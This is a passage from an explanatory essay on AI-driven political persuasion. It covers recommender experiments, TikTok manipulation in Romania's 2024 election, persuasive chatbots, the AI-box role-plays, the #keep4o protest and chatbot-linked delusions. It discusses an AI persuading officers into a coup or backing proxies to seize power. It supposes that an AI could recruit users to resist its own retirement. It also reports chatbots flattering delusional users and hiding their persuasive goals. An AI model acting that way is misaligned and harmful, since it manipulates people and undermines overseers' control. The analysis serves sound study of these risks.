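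In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) built a simple simulation of media recommendation and trained an algorithm to make the recommendations using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The algorithm learned to make recommendations that changed the simulated users' preferences, which they call user tampering. They also argue that the usual remedies for similar problems in AI do not prevent it.

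*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) proposes checking how a recommender would change users' preferences before it goes live. The method estimates how preferences respond to recommendations, predicts how a new system would shift them, and compares the result with a "safe" baseline, such as users' initial preferences or those they would have developed from random recommendations. In simulations, recommenders penalized for departing from the baseline stayed significantly closer to it. Applying the method to real people is harder because preferences cannot be observed directly and designers have to assume how they lead to clicks.

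Both papers use simulated users designed to have changeable preferences. They show that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it operates on a real platform. X's published formula adds up the expected responses to each post and leaves out the post's effect on responses a hundred posts later. But it does reward one response with lasting consequences, following the author. Follows mattered a great deal in an experiment on an earlier version of X's feed.

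### What happened when researchers changed the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The three-month study, which Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, included more than 20,000 people on each platform. People with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

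In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether turning an algorithm on has a larger effect than turning one off. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in either direction. The table shows the effects in percentage points, where positive numbers mean a more conservative result.

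| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of turning the algorithm on are distinguishable from zero but imprecise. The interval for policy priorities, for example, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. None of the effects of turning it off is distinguishable from zero, even though three times as many people took part in that comparison.

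Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and 58% fewer by news organisations. People new to the algorithm started following conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched to the algorithm. Anyone who then turned it off would have kept seeing the activists they had started following. The people in Meta's study had presumably also started following many of their accounts while using the algorithm, which would explain why removing it had so little effect.

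Experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether fit this explanation, since leaving the platform also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving reduced polarisation. In another, from 2020, leaving reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

The explanation could still be wrong, because people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. The results held after adjustment for age, education and similar characteristics, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. Even if the explanation is right, Facebook's algorithm may never have had a political effect, since X had a different audience and a more political feed.

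*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment on X. Researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy, then moved them up or down in the algorithmic feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. People who saw fewer of these posts became about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became about 2 points cooler, Northeastern Global News reports. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, said participants basically could not notice the change.

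Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on this kind of hostility, even after seven weeks. This conflicts less than it seems with the result from Piccardi and colleagues, who moved only the posts most likely to affect the feeling they were measuring, whereas X's algorithm rearranges entertainment, news and politics together. The Piccardi experiment is also closer to the choice a platform's owner faces, because most users already have an algorithmic feed and the owner can change what it promotes.

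Gauthier and colleagues' experiment changed opinions about policies and current events, but not party loyalty. Most of the change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely shifted. The AI that out-argued champion debaters had a larger effect in a quarter of an hour, although on different questions and a different scale. But a feed can influence people as they scroll, without their having to agree to a conversation and pay attention to it.

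### When an owner steers the feed

Systems that maximise engagement can develop a political lean simply because one side's posts get more responses, so a conservative lean in X's feed does not prove that its owner, Elon Musk, ordered one. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Musk bought the company. The audit *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) found a lean in the same direction on a platform with different owners.

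This also makes a deliberate lean easy to hide. In the example with three posts, an owner who wanted free buses could multiply the score of every favourable bus story by 1.6. If a reply has a weight of 1, the news report's score would rise from 0.21 to 0.34, overtaking the dog post. Each user would see an ordinary news story at the top of an ordinary feed. Publishing the code helps outsiders check for this only if the company includes the numbers the code uses. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that Twitter's 2023 release left out key parameters.

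The best-measured case of a platform deliberately changing its users' political behaviour is a Facebook experiment on 61 million American adults, which Bond and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2012. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, nearly all of these users saw a message at the top of their feeds that encouraged them to vote and showed pictures of friends who had already clicked an "I Voted" button. One much smaller group saw the message without the pictures, and another saw no message. Using public voting records for a sample of these users, the researchers estimated that the message with pictures raised turnout by less than half a percentage point. They detected no effect from the message without pictures. They estimated the total gain at about 340,000 votes, most of them from friends of the people who had seen the message.

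The message contained no argument and did not favour a party. If Facebook had shown it only to one party's supporters, most of the extra votes would probably have gone to that party, and its opponents would have seen nothing unusual in their feeds. Even so, half a percentage point is a small effect. It produced hundreds of thousands of votes only because Facebook could reach 60 million people in a day, and that many votes would decide only a close election.

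### Romania's annulled election

People who do not control a recommender system can still exploit it by faking the responses it learns from. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending, and polls four weeks earlier had put him below 1%. *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, describes how a campaign promoted him on TikTok. The platform has nearly 9 million users in Romania, a country of 19 million people.

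Organisers used Telegram and Discord channels to hand out ready-made videos, and told supporters to edit each one so that TikTok would treat it as original. They also told supporters to post favourable comments, with particular hashtags and emojis, under popular posts, especially those of rival candidates. The large number of comments naming Georgescu made him look like an emerging trend, so TikTok's algorithm recommended more videos about him, even to people who had been watching something else.

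The campaign also used more than 100 influencers, with over 8 million followers between them, who did not realise whom they were helping. They received about €78 for every 20,000 followers to post videos describing an "ideal candidate" without naming one. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. Separately, one donor sent at least $381,000 through TikTok's gift system to influencers who openly supported Georgescu.

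Investigators still disagree about who was behind this and how large it was. Romanian intelligence described a network of nearly 25,000 TikTok accounts that became active two weeks before the vote. But TikTok told the authorities it had found no evidence of such a network, according to a report by US lawmakers covered in bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*. TikTok did remove about 27,000 fake accounts run by a seller of fake engagement. VSquare reports that these had only 70,800 followers in total, and VIGINUM notes that they mainly promoted the AUR party and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu.

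In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general said that four companies with clear links to Russia had targeted Romanians during the campaign (Romania Insider, *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says*, 2025). Prosecutors also sent Georgescu to trial on a charge of complicity in an attempted coup, alongside an alleged paramilitary leader. The European Commission opened an inquiry into TikTok's recommender system in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and had not finished it by early 2026. Two years after the election, Romania had still not published an official report on the affair (Digi24, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport*, 2026).

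Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round on 6 December 2024, twelve days after the vote, without waiting for these answers. *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment* (Rachieru, 2026) lists the grounds as the presidency restated them in November 2026: opaque use of algorithms and funding, unlabelled political advertising, and Georgescu's declaration that he had spent nothing. Russian interference was not one of them, as President Nicușor Dan said that month, though he clarified within hours that Moscow had tried to manipulate the election, according to *2024* (Elbers, 2026). The presidency concedes that the court's evidence was incomplete at the time but says later checks have confirmed it.

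The number of votes the campaign won is harder to establish. The presidency argues that the campaign must have changed the result, because Georgescu was polling at 3% two weeks before the election and finished with 23%. The gap shows that his support grew quickly or that the polls missed it, but not that TikTok was the cause. VIGINUM puts his support at 10.6% a few days before the vote. It also found similar operations on Facebook and Instagram, and accepts that extra visibility cannot by itself explain why people voted for him. Many Romanians may already have wanted an outsider, in which case the campaign only had to make them aware of him.

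Still, the campaign could have mattered even if it produced only a minority of Georgescu's 2 million votes. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, who missed the run-off. If roughly a sixth of his voters would have stayed at home without the campaign, it put him in the run-off. At the $53 per vote that Chen and colleagues estimated for a chatbot, 350,000 votes would cost about $18.6 million, many times the known payments on TikTok. The campaign surely had other costs, but it could be cheap because TikTok had already assembled the audience.

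None of this gave Georgescu control of the state. Election officials rejected his later bid for the presidency, and Dan holds the office.

### Joining ranking and conversation

Recommender systems can reach almost everybody on a platform but cannot answer objections. The chatbots that beat champion debaters could do so, but somebody else had to find and pay their listeners. A company that owns both a feed and a chatbot could use the feed to pick out users who tend to reply to political questions, show them an opening line from the chatbot when they are most likely to stop and read, and later show them posts that repeat whatever had persuaded them.

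In Wisconsin, about 0.9% of the people who received a campaign's text replied to its chatbot. If a platform with 100 million adult users got the same reply rate, it would have 900,000 conversations, and a lasting effect of 5 points would move 45,000 votes. Unlike a campaign that pays for each text, the platform could try new opening lines the next day at almost no cost and learn within minutes which ones people answered. If 5% of users eventually replied, the same effect would move 250,000 votes.

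A feed might also make the chatbot's effect last longer. Most of the effect of a single AI conversation disappears within months, but people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment kept following the accounts they had found. If a chatbot got somebody to follow three activists, those activists would keep making the case after the conversation ended.

A system that combined a persuasive chatbot with a feed that selects its audience would have trouble learning what wins power. A platform can record replies and follows immediately, but it has no record of how people vote. A system that maximises replies might get them by agreeing with people or by annoying them. No published experiment appears to have tested such a combination, and only the platforms could do so at full scale.

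## Limits set by distrust and rival messages

A company that could show a persuasive chatbot to every user of its platform would still need those users to believe the chatbot, and its rivals could argue back. Some writers think these obstacles will prevent any persuader, however clever, from being much more persuasive than the best humans. Others think people seem hard to persuade only because nobody has yet been good enough at it.

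### How people vet what they hear

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that there is a low limit to how far people can be persuaded. On the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another, and they generally ignore somebody who points to help them find something. Humans rely on communication for almost everything. Mercier thinks this was possible only because they also evolved ways to check what they hear, which he calls "open vigilance".

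People's most basic check on a claim is to compare it with what they already believe. Most people told there is an elephant in their garden will not believe it. A claim that conflicts with their beliefs can still convince them if it comes with a good argument, or from someone they trust to know the truth and tell it. Mercier says that tired or distracted people stop changing their minds rather than becoming easier to persuade. During the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners and made them read Mao for hours, but converted almost none.

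The failure of brainwashing is strong evidence against near-unlimited manipulation, but much weaker evidence against persuasion by an AI that offers arguments. The AI in the 2026 experiments made about 37 factual claims per conversation, many of them presumably about things on which the listener had no existing beliefs. People barely noticed when claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's sense of having learned a lot. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) proposes that training chatbots to be useful may also give them traits that bypass people's vigilance. The experiments are compatible with this, but also with the simpler explanation that people can't check claims about subjects they know little about.

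Mercier's better defence is his distinction between beliefs that guide behaviour and beliefs people hold without acting on them. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents will be afraid to talk about it, but people who say the CIA organised the 9/11 attacks usually do so without any apparent fear of the CIA. Mercier thinks people are less vigilant about beliefs that do them no harm. A survey participant's opinion of a British policy proposal has almost no effect on the participant, whereas a colonel who wrongly believes that a coup will succeed may go to prison. The experiments may therefore have measured persuasion when people were least vigilant.

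Mercier agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that his view implies an AI would end up not much more persuasive than the most charismatic humans, though he said he knew little about language models. He argued that even the best possible model would improve on an experienced journalist's writing by less than the journalist improves on an untrained person's. This has held up fairly well for single messages, where the models tested were about as persuasive as human writers. It failed in typed conversation, where champion debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than random members of the public and the AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters.

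Mercier expected any gain in persuasion to come from personal replies. He assumed that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more readers if he could talk to each of them, but could not see how anyone would do this on a large scale, because people don't have the time. Chatbots now let a persuader hold that many conversations, though each listener still has to make time for one.

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez also expect that changing public opinion durably and at scale will remain difficult, even when AI use is widespread. Hackenburg and colleagues cite them in noting that existing attitudes and limited attention have always held back such change, and that AI does not obviously remove either obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues' own follow-up supports this, since only 1.9 points of the AI's 12.9-point effect remained months later. But a plotter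 who needs to persuade a few officers for one night does not need durable change or a large audience. Nyhan and colleagues expect AI to matter more by making it easier for less capable groups to produce content and monitor people, and by letting states build their preferred narratives into the technology.

### How much room there is for skill

Another argument for a ceiling on persuasion is that politics leaves less room for skill than chess does. In chess the rules stay the same and the stronger player wins reliably, but a speech that wins one election may lose the next because prices have risen or a war has started. Few politicians have risen to power repeatedly in different circumstances, which would be the clearest sign of skill. A reader commenting on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that evolution may already have made humans very good at persuasion because, unlike mathematics,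 it has long helped people to reproduce.

The 2026 experiments support part of this argument. Human persuaders within each group differed very little. Across the groups, a persuader one standard deviation above average would move people by an estimated 0.7 points or so more than an average one. But Hackenburg and colleagues calculated that a new persuader from any of the groups in the first two studies would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. The human persuaders were similar at least partly because they all had to type, so the narrow range among them is little evidence of how persuasive a system without that limit could be.

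The listener's reading speed also limits persuasion. Across the groups, the persuasive effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation when slowed to human speed and 37 at full speed. The effect was 4.2 points larger at full speed, or about 2.6 points for each doubling of the number of claims.

At full speed, the AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need about eight minutes to read that, and could read at most about 3,400 words in the whole conversation, without ever replying. If the pattern continued, spending all 14 minutes reading would add only about 2 points.

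This rough calculation estimates a limit only on how much an AI could gain by saying more in one conversation. A future system might choose much better arguments, or talk to somebody for hundreds of hours. The slowed AI only tied with coached debaters, so there is little sign so far that AI is especially good at choosing arguments. But that result covers only the models of 2026 and doesn't rule out such an ability in later ones.

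### Cult leaders and the AI box

Some human persuaders have had far more influence over their followers than any shown in these experiments. Charles Manson's followers murdered people for him in 1969. In 1978, more than 900 people died at Jonestown, the preacher Jim Jones's settlement, most of them after Jones told them to drink poison. But both men relied on more than words. Another reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that Manson used drugs and power games. Jones had isolated his followers in the jungle with armed guards, and about a third of the dead were children.

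These cases show that a persuader can gain extreme influence over some people. Near-unlimited manipulation would require the same influence over almost anyone the persuader chose. A cult leader keeps the people who respond and loses the rest, most of whom nobody hears about. If one person in 10,000 would follow a particular leader anywhere, a country of 50 million contains 5,000 such people. They could form a frightening movement, but unless generals are unusually susceptible, the chance that a given general is one of them is only 1 in 10,000.

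The AI-box role-plays test whether a persuader can win over someone who has already decided to refuse. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised them in 2002 to answer people who thought it would be safe to keep a very intelligent AI on a sealed computer and only talk to it. One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who can let it out. They type to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but must keep talking. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats.

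Yudkowsky played the AI twice that year, promising to pay the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if they held out, and both let him out. Some people then offered stakes of thousands of dollars. In a passage quoted in *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky recalls that he played three more games, won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Another player, Tuxedage, reports two wins and proposes rule changes in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*.

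Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are weak evidence. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and they were not a random sample. After the first two games, Yudkowsky said he would play only people who believed in boxing an AI and couldn't imagine giving in, but the people who later offered thousands of dollars seemed to him merely curious. The rules also keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

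The rules make the AI player's task easier than a real escape in some ways. The player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, so a claimed cure for cancer works if the player says it does. The gatekeeper can't consult real friends or ask for a week to think, and letting out an imaginary AI harms nobody. Still, if the reports are honest, a human persuader took only hours to change the minds of at least a few people who had set out to refuse. That is a good reason not to rely on one confident guard. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers, which would be closer to the problem of taking over a state, but did not report playing it.

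### Whether people would become wary

People might resist AI persuasion more if they knew about it, but telling them that an AI wrote a message does not seem to be enough. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message from GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

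The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0). Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain why it had so little effect. However, the label described the AI as an expert, and Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which few people had firm views.

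People's stated views of AI are a poor guide to how much it influences them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes one study in which people rated a source as less competent when they learned it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people considered human advisers more trustworthy, but language models persuaded them just as well as humans did in everyday moral dilemmas.

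A warning about the chatbot's purpose works much better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same notice and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive goal.

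| What people saw | Average change in support (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group, including the one with no label, said so afterwards. Learning the AI's purpose halved its persuasive effect. People who knew the purpose argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

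If AI persuasion became notorious, many people might suspect any chatbot that brought up politics, but this general suspicion would probably protect them less than the warning did, because the warning proved that the chatbot had been instructed to deceive them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that people might get used to a warning they saw often. Even with the warning, the chatbot moved people about as far as professional canvassers in the 2026 experiments moved people who had no warning, although the issues and methods were different.

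Notoriety could limit persuasion more by making people refuse to talk at all. The experiment could not measure this because it required at least two rounds of conversation. A campaign could get around such refusals by having volunteers send the AI's replies under their own names. If people then stopped trusting strangers altogether, Wiblin expects that most would become indifferent and stubborn rather than be persuaded, and Mercier agrees. That outcome would do little to help a country whose rulers had already taken power.

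### Two persuaders and one voter

Most political persuaders face an opponent. In the simplest model of a contest, each side has one conversation with the same voter, and the second conversation adds to or subtracts from the effect of the first. Pooling three of their 2026 studies, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that elite debaters moved people by 8.3 points and that the AI moved them by 4.6 points more, which puts the AI's effect at about 12.9 points. The table applies these results to an imaginary contest over free buses.

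| Argues for free buses | Argues against | Net shift towards free buses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Nobody | 12.9 |
| AI | Random member of the public | 8.2 |
| AI | Elite debater | 4.6 |
| AI | Equally good AI | 0 |

If the sides reach different numbers of people, the average shift across all voters is:

(share the first side reaches × its effect) − (share the second side reaches × its effect)

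A side with only elite debaters could cancel out the AI by reaching about 55% more voters, since the AI's effect of 12.9 points is about 1.55 times the debaters' 8.3. It would struggle to do this in practice, because the debaters held 1,030 conversations in the first study, while a campaign chatbot can hold thousands in a day. If both sides have equally good AI, a side that reaches 20% of voters gains an average of 1.9 points over one that reaches 5%.

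The danger in this model comes from unequal access to good AI, unequal reach, or a government that silences one side. Unequal access could be hard to see. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone can use the best systems, the companies that supply them can decide which positions their models will argue for. A party might find that its chatbot argued weakly for its tax policy and never learn why. On the other hand, cheap and equal access could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

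The experiments never had two persuaders argue opposite sides to the same person, so it is an assumption that one's effect can be subtracted from the other's. The assumption could fail, for example, if the two speak to the person at different times. In the *Science* experiments, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If an AI spoke to a voter a month before the election and its effect faded at that rate, about 5 of its 12.9 points would remain. An elite debater who spoke to the voter the night before the election could then outweigh the AI by about 3 points.

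The effect of an argument also depends on the listener's initial view. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people initially fairly opposed to a proposal (the 25th percentile of agreement), but 3.7 points among those fairly supportive (the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues think this may partly be because supporters' agreement had less room to rise. If so, when the AI has just increased a voter's support for free buses, that support has more room to fall, and the opponent may reverse more of the change than the table suggests.

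An opponent can also attack the AI's claims directly. In the experiments, nobody pointed out the false ones. A rival campaign has good reason to check its opponent's figures and tell voters which are wrong. This would help less if the rival's chatbot also made false accusations, since voters might then ignore both chatbots.

Many voters would never hear both sides. If people mostly talk to chatbots they already agree with, the conversations may raise turnout on both sides without changing many minds. The extra votes would still roughly cancel out if the two sides had the same number of supporters to mobilise.

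### Whether a small edge is enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues from the example of past dictators, and its case does not depend on near-unlimited powers. It denies that these dictators were merely lucky, noting that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, and that such open ambition is far more common among dictators than among other people. This shows that trying matters, but not how much skill does, because success could require trying and still depend mostly on luck. The paper accepts that most people with such ambitions fail, which is why it proposes a portfolio of proxies.

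Whether superhuman persuasion could win power depends on how quickly rivals adapt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking power requires five successes in a row. A plotter with a 50% chance at each step succeeds overall about 3% of the time, and a slightly more persuasive plotter with a 60% chance succeeds nearly 8% of the time. But if an AI backs 20 plotters of the second kind and their chances are independent, at least one succeeds about 80% of the time.

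If each failure instead alerts rivals and halves the next proxy's chance, the probability that any proxy ever succeeds is only about 15%, and adding more proxies hardly changes it. The friend, who sees power as an efficient market, is in effect assuming this second version. The author replies that this market has not been "robust to political geniuses during trying times", and expects AI itself to cause a crisis, for instance through unemployment.

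The response can be quick, as it was in Romania, where the court annulled the election within two weeks. Rivals may not be able to become more persuasive themselves, since coaching did not measurably improve the elite debaters. They could still use the same AI, expose the campaign or arrest the people behind it, but only if they notice the attempt. An election campaign is hard to miss, but if a private approach to one officer fails and the officer keeps quiet, rivals learn nothing from it.

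## Deep influence over a few people

A plotter who approaches officers in private has to change a few officers' minds completely, but does not need to change the average officer's opinion. Most persuasion experiments report averages, so they provide little evidence of how often people change their minds completely.

Suppose 1,000 officers rate their willingness to join a coup from 0 to 100. All of them start at 15, and an officer will join only if their rating is above 90. An AI talks to each of them, and the average rises by 2 points. If every officer moved to 17, none will join. But the average would also rise by 2 points if 25 officers moved to 95 and the rest stayed at 15, and then those 25 would join.

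Researchers could tell these results apart by measuring how much each person's views changed, but they would probably miss a rarer effect. If an AI could completely win over 1 person in 10,000, an experiment in which 2,000 people talked to it would have about an 82% chance of including no such person.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked to a balanced one. But the study had only 83 participants, and these percentages do not show how much anyone's opinion changed. The better evidence on large changes comes from people who use chatbots for weeks or months.

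### Weeks of conversation

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of this kind, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship, with jokes, simulated emotions and claims of lived experience, and others cold and formal.

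The warm versions left people 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended than the cold versions did. They also moved people's view of the AI about 14 points from "tool" towards "friend". Belief that AI systems are conscious rose by 5 points, although a single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a month later. The model's claims of emotion and experience indirectly supported the idea that AI is conscious, although the researchers had not set the model to argue for it.

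Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that about 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. This group includes people who talked to the cold versions, and some probably landed in it by chance because their ratings varied from week to week. The warm versions added about one such person for every 23 who used them, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

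People became most attached to a moderately warm model, and the warmest version put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to the most effective level of warmth, so a persuader would gain little by making a model much warmer.

Some people also use chatbots far more than average. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user spent nearly 28. Heavier users were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial dependence. This is a correlation, and growing dependence could also cause heavier use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that, in an earlier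 five-week study, attachment rose but dependency did not among 89 people who used chatbots socially every day.

Most of these effects are mild. Someone who is a little sad to say goodbye to a chatbot may still refuse to do anything difficult for it. Neither of the two large trials tested whether attached users would take a serious risk because the chatbot asked.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best example of attached users taking action is their protest against OpenAI. On 7 August 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. Within hours, users were posting petitions and testimonials, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

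In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for practical purposes, such as creative work for a business. Some users also objected to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a small group produced much of the protest.

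On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, with about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, with activity highest around the retirement in February. OpenAI went ahead anyway. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by then.

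The protest was therefore loudest when it failed. In August, OpenAI had taken the default model away from most users at once, and restoring it as an option was presumably cheap. By February, the company risked losing few customers. The users delayed the model's retirement by six months but never gained any control over the decision.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its removal. The model need not intend this. Neither Lai nor Wu offers evidence that GPT-4o recruited its defenders. Its training had probably rewarded replies that people liked, and some people liked them enough to campaign for it. An AI that did aim to stay in operation could perhaps win defenders in the same way, and a six-month delay might help it. But posting a hashtag takes little effort, and the protest does not show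 how many of these users would have broken a law or risked their jobs.

### Delusions in long conversations

Some chatbot users have developed much more extreme beliefs. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people reportedly harmed psychologically by their chatbot use. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking. About half of the logs included invented scientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was sentient.

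The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample themselves. In all but one of the logs, the chatbots claimed to have feelings or otherwise implied that they were sentient. In more than a third of their messages, they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot sent it.

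These logs can't show how often such delusions occur, because the participants came forward or reached the researchers through a support group and journalists. Three other sources give estimates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers ChatGPT users. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre.

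| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possibly heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which the user seemed to adopt a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose notes linked chatbot use to worsening psychosis | 0.013% |

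The rates measure different things. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 0.07% is at least 560,000 people, but many of them would have had these symptoms without using a chatbot. The Claude figure is a share of conversations, not people, and is probably too low because users who act on a false belief may never return to mention it. The hospital figure leaves out every patient whose doctor did not ask about chatbots or did not write down the answer.

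The hospital records also suggest that chatbots rarely cause psychosis in people with no existing symptoms. Of the 28 patients in that group, Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 and triggered new ones in only three, or about one in every 72,000 patients in the records. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, so people in the early stages of illness may be especially vulnerable. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence cannot yet establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

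Developers did not design these chatbots to spread delusions. Sharma and colleagues found that the chatbot seldom invented the false belief. More often, a user suggested that colleagues or the government were watching them, the chatbot agreed emphatically, and the user built a larger theory on its answer. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort their beliefs, so a developer that trains a model on user approval may accidentally reward this behaviour. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested chatbots newer than GPT-4o on conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways associated with them.

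A chatbot's agreement may even compete with expert advice. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict his doctors. But drugs had already induced his manic episode, so the case does not show that a chatbot could have this effect on a healthy person.

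These cases are evidence that a few people can form extreme beliefs over long conversations with a chatbot. They are poor evidence that somebody could choose the belief and the person in advance, since the ideas mostly came from the users. A more realistic method would be to find somebody who already has a useful suspicion and reinforce it. If a colonel half believes that her general is plotting against her, an AI that agrees with her about every new piece of evidence might move her much further than it could move a contented colonel.

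### Influence through drafts and summaries

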